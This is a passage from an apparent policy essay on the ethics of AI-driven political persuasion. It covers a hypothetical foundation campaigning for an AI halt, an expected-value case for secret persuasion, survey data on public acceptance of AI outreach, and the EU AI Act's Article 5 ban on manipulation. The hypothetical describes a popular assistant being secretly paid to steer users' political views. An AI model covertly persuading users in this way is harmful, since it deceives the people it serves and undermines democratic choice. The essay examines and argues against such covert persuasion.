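A hard case helps show how these views differ. Suppose a foundation is convinced that AI systems could soon kill most of humanity, and the same country of 10 million people is about to vote on halting their development. The foundation could run a clearly labelled chatbot that argues for the halt, or secretly pay the maker of a popular assistant to have it mention the danger whenever a conversation allows.

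If the nudge conditions carry over unchanged, the labelled chatbot is clearly acceptable, and the hidden one is harder to rule out than it should be. Almost everyone wants to survive, so the foundation can claim that it steers people towards what they want by their own judgement. It may also be willing to defend its methods, at least once the danger has passed. But voters who agree that survival matters may disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, whether a halt would prevent it, and how many cures or jobs would be lost. The foundation's claim to meet the welfare condition then rests only on its own answers to those questions.

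Stricter conditions would rule out the hidden assistant but allow the labelled chatbot, provided that each user was told its purpose and someone had checked its claims. But disclosing a chatbot's purpose halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The same reduction here would lower the number of minds changed from 105,000 to about 52,000, which could decide the outcome of a close vote.

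A test of democratic legitimacy would allow the labelled chatbot too, but it would also cover whether opponents of the halt could see what the chatbot was telling people and use a similar model to reply. Like a political party, the foundation needn't pay for its opponents' campaign. But if the company that supplies the model refuses to let people use it to argue against a halt, the contest is unfair even though the foundation has been honest.

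The foundation could accept all this and still argue that the stakes outweigh it. Let *p* be the chance that a halt would prevent the catastrophe, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the halt. A halt is worthwhile if

$$pL > C$$

Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 20. Then a halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 2 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. The foundation believes the chance is 10 percent, so it expects a net gain of 80. Compared with that gain, the wrong of misleading some chatbot users looks minor. The foundation might add that people have to be alive to govern themselves, and that the companies building these systems never asked the public's permission to take the risk.

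Anyone who thinks that deception is sometimes permissible to save a life should take this argument seriously. But the probability it relies on may be wrong. If the true chance is 1 percent, the halt brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, so successful persuasion makes the country worse off. The larger *L* is, the lower the probability needed to favor a halt, so someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify manipulating the public on very weak evidence.

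The problem gets worse when many institutions follow the same rule. Suppose that a halt isn't worthwhile, and that ten institutions study the question independently. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

So if every institution is allowed to secretly persuade the public once it is convinced of a danger, the public will probably face a hidden campaign for a mistaken policy. The institution that acts will be one that overestimated the danger, much as the published studies of a useless nudge are the ones that found an effect by chance. An AI company could use the same reasoning to justify secretly persuading the public against a halt. It would already have a chatbot to use, and it might sincerely believe that a halt would let a hostile country win or delay cures for millions of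 people.

The foundation could also be wrong to hold back, because if the danger is real, the country may vote for disaster. The possibility of error therefore doesn't show that the foundation should stay silent. It favours open persuasion, because other people can then examine the foundation's evidence and point out its mistakes. They may need help to do so, since listeners in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. If the persuasion is hidden, critics can't respond to it, and listeners don't know that they might need critics.

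The argument from stakes is even weaker because the effects of persuasion fade. A halt might have to last for years, but most of a model's effect fades much sooner. A hidden campaign might win the vote and then lose its majority, and if anyone exposed it, people might distrust later warnings that were true. Secrecy would be easier to justify in an emergency that one vote could permanently end, but that case would also leave the least opportunity to correct a mistake.

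### Do people accept political outreach by AI?

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to people about it. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would talk to people, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade them.

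The table shows how much each feature changed the answers on seven-point scales.

| | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of a human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

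People objected to the use of AI about as much as to the attempt to persuade, but apparently for different reasons. They felt that persuasion threatened their freedom, and mostly saw AI as an improper way to campaign. Using AI made a campaign about 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable, roughly the size of the shift in opinion that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla got from an open conversation. The two objections didn't reinforce each other, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In Britain, using AI made less difference on some measures when the campaign was trying to persuade.

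AI made no measurable difference to whether people were willing to take part. A campaign might therefore reach as many people with a chatbot as with human volunteers, but damage its reputation. That damage could be serious for the foundation in the hard case, which needs people to trust its warnings.

These participants only imagined the encounter. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's other experiment, people who had talked to a chatbot and knew its purpose rated the campaign's methods about 4.5 out of 7 on average, while average acceptability here was about 3.6. The studies differ in too many ways to show that experience makes people more tolerant, but the comparison is a reason not to treat the lower figure as settled public opinion. Even settled public opinion wouldn't show that a practice was legitimate, because a majority can be comfortable with manipulation that favours its own side.

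### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 is the part of the AI Act that bans certain uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break its ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
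- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

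The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. A model that learned deceptive techniques in training could fall under it, although the Commission would generally excuse incidental errors if the provider had taken suitable precautions. Lawful persuasion is outside the ban, so the foundation's labelled chatbot would almost certainly be legal under Article 5 if its claims were honest.

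The hidden assistant might be legal under Article 5 too. It conceals its purpose, so a regulator could argue that its techniques are deceptive. But the Commission wants the ban read narrowly, and it interprets material distortion as a substantial impact on someone's behaviour. An average effect of one percentage point would be weak evidence of that. Harm would also be hard to establish. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that can add to these. Getting someone to vote for a halt they wouldn't otherwise have supported doesn't fit easily into that list.

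Article 5 mostly follows the logic of nudge ethics, in that it applies when someone has impaired a person's decision and that person may suffer as a result. A campaign that slightly influences millions of people could change a law without affecting anyone in this way. A regulator would still have some grounds for applying Article 5 to such a campaign, because the guidelines count effects on how people form opinions, treat the number of people affected as relevant to whether a harm is significant, and name elections as a sensitive setting.

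Fritzen proposes that the law treat damage to autonomy as a harm even when it causes no material loss. This would make it easier to act against the hidden assistant. But regulators would also have to decide which influences damage autonomy, and a broad definition could cover much ordinary advertising and campaigning. A duty to disclose political instructions given to a chatbot would be narrower, and regulators could enforce it without proving that anyone was harmed.
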